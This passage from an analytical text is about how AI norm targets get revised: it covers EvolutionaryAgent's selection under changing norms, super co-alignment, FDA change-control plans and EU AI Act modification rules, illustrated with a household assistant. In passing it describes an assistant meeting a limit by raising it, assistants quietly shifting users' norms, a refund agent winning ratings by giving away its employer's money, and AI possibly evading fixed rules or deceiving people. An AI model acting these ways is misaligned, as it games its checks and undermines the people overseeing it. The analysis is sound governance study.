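If the family makes health news private, someone has to change the assistant's reference, or repair will keep restoring a rule the family no longer wants. References also have to change when a legislature passes a law, a child grows up, or people discover that the old one was a mistake.

Letting the assistant change the reference is risky because, like the outer loop in Agent Cybernetics, the assistant could meet a limit by raising it. An update rule whose only feedback is the size of the violation counts raising the limit and giving fewer detailed answers as equally successful. Raising the limit is also easier because it takes one edit to a file, whereas giving fewer detailed answers requires the assistant to lose a habit.

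### Why a norm may appear to have changed

Suppose the assistant's records suggest that the family accepts far more openness than it did a year ago. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

- The family's norm changed for reasons of its own. The developers should update the reference.
- The assistant misread the family, perhaps because only the parents rate its answers. The developers should correct its records and leave the reference alone.
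- The assistant changed the norm through performative feedback. The family should decide whether to keep the change, preferably after some time without the influence that caused it.

| Evidence | Norm changed independently | Assistant misread it | Assistant changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with each member | They state the new norm | They state the old norm | They state the new norm |
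| Similar families with a different assistant | They changed too | They did not change | They changed less or not at all |
| What changed first | People's views | The assistant's records | The assistant's behaviour |
| A few months of the old behaviour | People ask for the new behaviour | People are content | People may return to the old norm |

The last test can mislead, because a norm that the assistant created may persist after the assistant stops reinforcing it.

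A developer with many customers could measure all three effects at once. Suppose 1,000 households accept at most 25 detailed answers a month on average. With their consent, the developer gives a random half of them a talkative assistant and the other half a reserved one. A year later, human interviewers find that the average limit is 40 in the talkative group and 30 in the reserved group. In the talkative assistants' records, the average is 45. Of the apparent rise from 25 to 45, 5 came from society at large, 10 from the talkative assistant's influence and 5 from misreading.

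The calculation assumes that the reserved assistant had no influence and that the two sets of households did not affect each other. If households with the talkative assistant changed their neighbours' habits, some of the assistant's influence would look like independent social change. A single family has no comparison group, but it can keep a dated record of what each member wanted and spend a month without the assistant before revising a rule.

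### EvolutionaryAgent: selection under changing norms

In *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build agents that follow changing norms. Their method, EvolutionaryAgent, keeps a population of agents and lets the ones that best fit current norms reproduce. The description of each agent's personality, career and outlook on life evolves, while the language model's parameters stay fixed.

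The agents live in a simulated town between 2000 and 2050, and the town's norm changes every decade. In 2000 the norm calls for good education for everyone, in 2020 for environmental sustainability, and in 2040 for stronger democratic institutions. Selection works as follows:

1. The agents move around the town, talk to one another and store what happens in memory.
2. Every two simulated years, each agent answers ten questions about how it serves the current norm.
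3. An observer, usually GPT-3.5-Turbo, reads the answers and a record of the agent's behaviour. It gives the agent a fitness score and written feedback.
4. The agents with the highest scores survive and reproduce. A child takes each trait from one of its two parents at random, and a language model may then rewrite the trait.
5. The children replace the agents with the lowest scores.

Li and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-Pro and Llama 2, and ran each experiment three times. They compared their method, EvolutionaryAgent, with ReAct and Reflexion, two designs in which an agent learns from feedback without selection. ReAct's scores fell when the norm changed and then recovered. Reflexion, which adds self-criticism, did better within each decade, but its scores also dropped sharply when the norm changed because its memory still held lessons about the old one. EvolutionaryAgent's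 scores stayed fairly steady, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro they kept rising.

Li and colleagues explain that a varied population probably contains some agents that already suit the next norm. Two other results fit this explanation. Larger populations tended to score higher, and rewriting traits more often raised the average score but made results less predictable. The agents also got better at ordinary tasks as they adapted, though this test used only 50 questions from each of three sets.

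### Whether fitness means alignment

The method assumes that an agent with a high score under current norms is aligned, but the observer relies heavily on what agents write about themselves. In 2040, it gave 5 points to a "Quantum Reality Architect" and 3 to an "Augmented Reality Experience Designer", and the designer did not survive. The architect wrote in general terms about partnerships, transparency and feedback systems, while the designer described virtual tours of government buildings and simulations that teach citizens their rights. The observer also had records of their behaviour, which may explain the difference. But it is hard to see from the answers alone why the architect did more for democracy, so selection may have favoured a way of writing.

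GPT-4's scores closely matched those of human evaluators, which suggests that they are not arbitrary. This agreement does not show that a high score reflects good conduct outside the simulation.

The norms were also easy to accept. Li and colleagues wrote all six for the main experiments, and an agent could satisfy a later one without giving up an earlier one. The household assistant faces a harder change when privacy replaces openness. The fitness score also doesn't depend on whether a norm is good. If the norm for 2030 had been to report neighbours who criticised the government, selection would have produced informers, and fitness would have gone up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that norms could become unethical, and ask for regulators to monitor the norms and step in.

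In a further experiment, the agents helped create the norms. A language model derived each new norm from the behaviour of the highest-scoring agents and a fixed direction that the researchers had chosen, towards a prosperous, democratic and technologically advanced society. Agents adapted in all three versions of this experiment. The fixed direction was a safeguard and the only part that did not evolve. Without it, the highest-scoring agents in each round would have set the norms for the next.

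Later experiments gave more reasons to separate approval from alignment. The refund agent in Shao and colleagues' work earned high ratings by giving away its employer's money. De Marzo and colleagues found groups of agents that kept an opinion their members would not have chosen if opinions had started evenly split. Other researchers have tried to predict norms as well as follow them. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, point to ProgressGym, a project that aims to track and predict moral progress and to regulate the feedback between people and AI. Prediction is also risky, because an assistant that acts on a norm it expects the family to adopt may cause the family to adopt it.

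### Human revision above a fixed core

One view is that people with recognised authority should change the targets through a known procedure, while a small core of rules remains that the system cannot change. The European Union's AI Act roughly follows this view. Legislators ban some practices, and companies define the purpose of each system. The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to override its output or stop it. Yang applies the same idea in software, proposing an agent that cannot write to its own tests or evaluator.

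The family's assistant could propose a new limit and present its evidence, but only the family could adopt the limit. The record would include who agreed, when, what the old limit was and which tests had to change. A core rule might forbid the assistant from ever giving medical details to strangers.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that such a core would last in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like those of people or animals. He argues that there is no single set of human values to put in the core, and that a written list can cover only what its authors imagined. He also expects an agent that learns throughout its life to lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, either gradually or by choice. The fall in refusals after self-training supports his view where the core consists of trained habits. It is less relevant to a rule in separate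 software that the agent cannot edit, although an agent might still find a way around such a rule. Minai does recommend some built-in features that cannot be changed.

Authorised revision is also slow. The European Commission proposed its latest amendments to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, and the EU's legislators signed them on July 8, 2026. An assistant that updated itself every night would have changed 231 times in between. The people with authority also may not bear the consequences. The parents may hold the assistant's account, while Maya and her grandfather lose their privacy.

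The same amendments also changed the law's core by adding new prohibited practices, which applied from December 2, 2026. A legal core is fixed only in the sense that changing it takes more people and more time than changing other rules.

### Continuous learning from social feedback

Li and colleagues want agents to learn norms from their surroundings. They argue that developers usually align models with values fixed in advance, whereas social norms mostly develop from the bottom up and keep changing. Repeated retraining is also expensive. An agent that learns from everyday reactions could notice a change that nobody announces, such as the grandfather falling silent whenever someone mentions his heart.

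The main weakness is that feedback can reward harm to a minority. Suppose three members of the family rate an open answer +1 and Maya rates it −2. The average is +0.25, so an assistant that learns from averages becomes more open despite Maya's strong objection. People who never rate anything have no influence, and a determined group could supply false ratings. Ratings also reflect the assistant's past influence on people, so a society that has locked in to a mistake would keep approving of it.

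These objections are strongest if feedback changes the targets automatically. Developers could instead use feedback as evidence, so that a run of complaints or silences prompts a review and people decide what to do. Feedback would still provide early warning, without the average rating determining the targets.

### Super co-alignment

Zeng and colleagues argue for "super co-alignment", in which humans and advanced AI shape their shared values together and people adapt as well as the AI. They think people cannot simply impose present human values on a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. They expect such a system to be able to revise those values and to ask for rights of its own.

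The proposal combines external oversight with intrinsic alignment. Under external oversight, humans make the final decision, supported by automated tools that find and explain conflicts of values. Intrinsic alignment would give the AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds, and empathy, so that it cares about people without being told to. Developers would have to begin while they can still control the system. Zeng and colleagues limit the joint design of values to AGI and superintelligence because they think weaker systems cannot take part in it.

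Under their draft principles, humans should respect AI's privacy and show empathy; AI should be altruistic, ensure safety and accept constraints; and both should build mutual trust.

Minai reaches a related conclusion from the more pessimistic premise that complete alignment is impossible. He expects people and AGI to keep accommodating each other. His standard, bounded alignment, is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This resembles a viable region, except that "almost everyone" could leave out Maya. He also predicts that kill switches will be futile for future autonomous agents, but developers can still withdraw the systems people use now, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

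When the assistant and the family both adapt, it is hard to tell whether they have agreed or one has simply given in. Suppose updates have led the assistant to favour 45 detailed answers a month, while the family wants 25. Each month, the family moves a fifth of the way towards the assistant's figure, and the assistant moves a tenth of the way towards the family's. They meet at about 38. If the rates were swapped, they would meet at about 32. The result depends on which side gives way faster, so it doesn't show what would be good for the family.

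Zeng and colleagues give humans the final decision and describe some red lines as inviolable, which limits this problem. But they also want AI to reconstruct its own safety boundaries as human values evolve, and they don't explain who decides whether a new boundary reflects human values or the AI's influence on them. They recognise that an AI could use its understanding of people to deceive them, and that harmony isn't guaranteed. Their paper proposes a research programme and cites early experiments with empathetic agents, but none in which people and an AI revised their values together.

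### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators already have to decide how a product may change after they approve it. In the United States, makers of medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, the agency authorises certain modifications in advance as part of the original application. It first issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025, which recommends that a plan contain:

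- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and installing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can install the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. The guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

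Under a plan, an outside authority first approves the rule for accepting a change. The maker then runs the tests but cannot lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets those requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text now in force.

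Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Developers of these systems must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen if a company hired only the applicants its system ranked highly, and the system then learned from those employees' careers. The wording is less clear about a system that gradually changes what employers want in an applicant.

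Most of these rules have not yet taken practical effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. The high-risk requirements now apply to systems in listed areas such as employment and education from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be relaxed.

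The boundary between a routine update and a substantial modification remains uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the research centre CERRE, gives the example of a hiring system that a company retrains on the past year's applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. CERRE's series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

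The high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the household assistant, because managing a family's private life is not one of the listed areas. If Maya's mother turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants at her shop, she could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. CERRE notes that her legal status would be less clear if she only asked a general assistant to summarise applications, and that the rules fit poorly if an agent takes up such work on its own.

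### An allowed update and a disallowed one

Suppose the grandfather wears a chest patch that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the software on new recordings from the same patch. Each new version must detect at least 95% of episodes overall and 93% in every age group, without causing more false alarms than before. Suppose also that the maker included the same plan in its EU assessment and that the patch counts as high-risk.

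| Update | Result on new recordings | United States | EU, once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained software | Detects 97% overall and at least 94% in every age group | Allowed under the plan | Allowed as a predetermined change |
| Retrained software | Detects 97% overall but 88% in people over 80 | Not allowed under the plan | Outside the exception; needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
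| Advice on doses of blood-thinning drugs | Any result | Needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment because the purpose has changed |

The update in the middle row improves the average but would make the patch worse for the grandfather if he were over 80. A plan with only an overall target would have allowed it.

An update can also follow its approved plan and still cause problems elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the rating system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose it used to rate 30% of patients as high-risk and now rates 20% that way. The 10% no longer rated high-risk get looser alarm thresholds, although the maker of the alarm system has changed nothing and never tested it with the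 new ratings. The hospital's care has changed without a substantial modification to either product.

These tools suit changes that a company can describe in advance. The maker of a self-evolving assistant cannot list everything it will learn, but could specify which parts may change, what tests each update must pass and how much the assistant's behaviour may change. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan avoids repeated assessments but allows changes that nobody has examined closely. A plan also keeps the standard set at approval, so someone has to revise it if patients or doctors come to expect something different.
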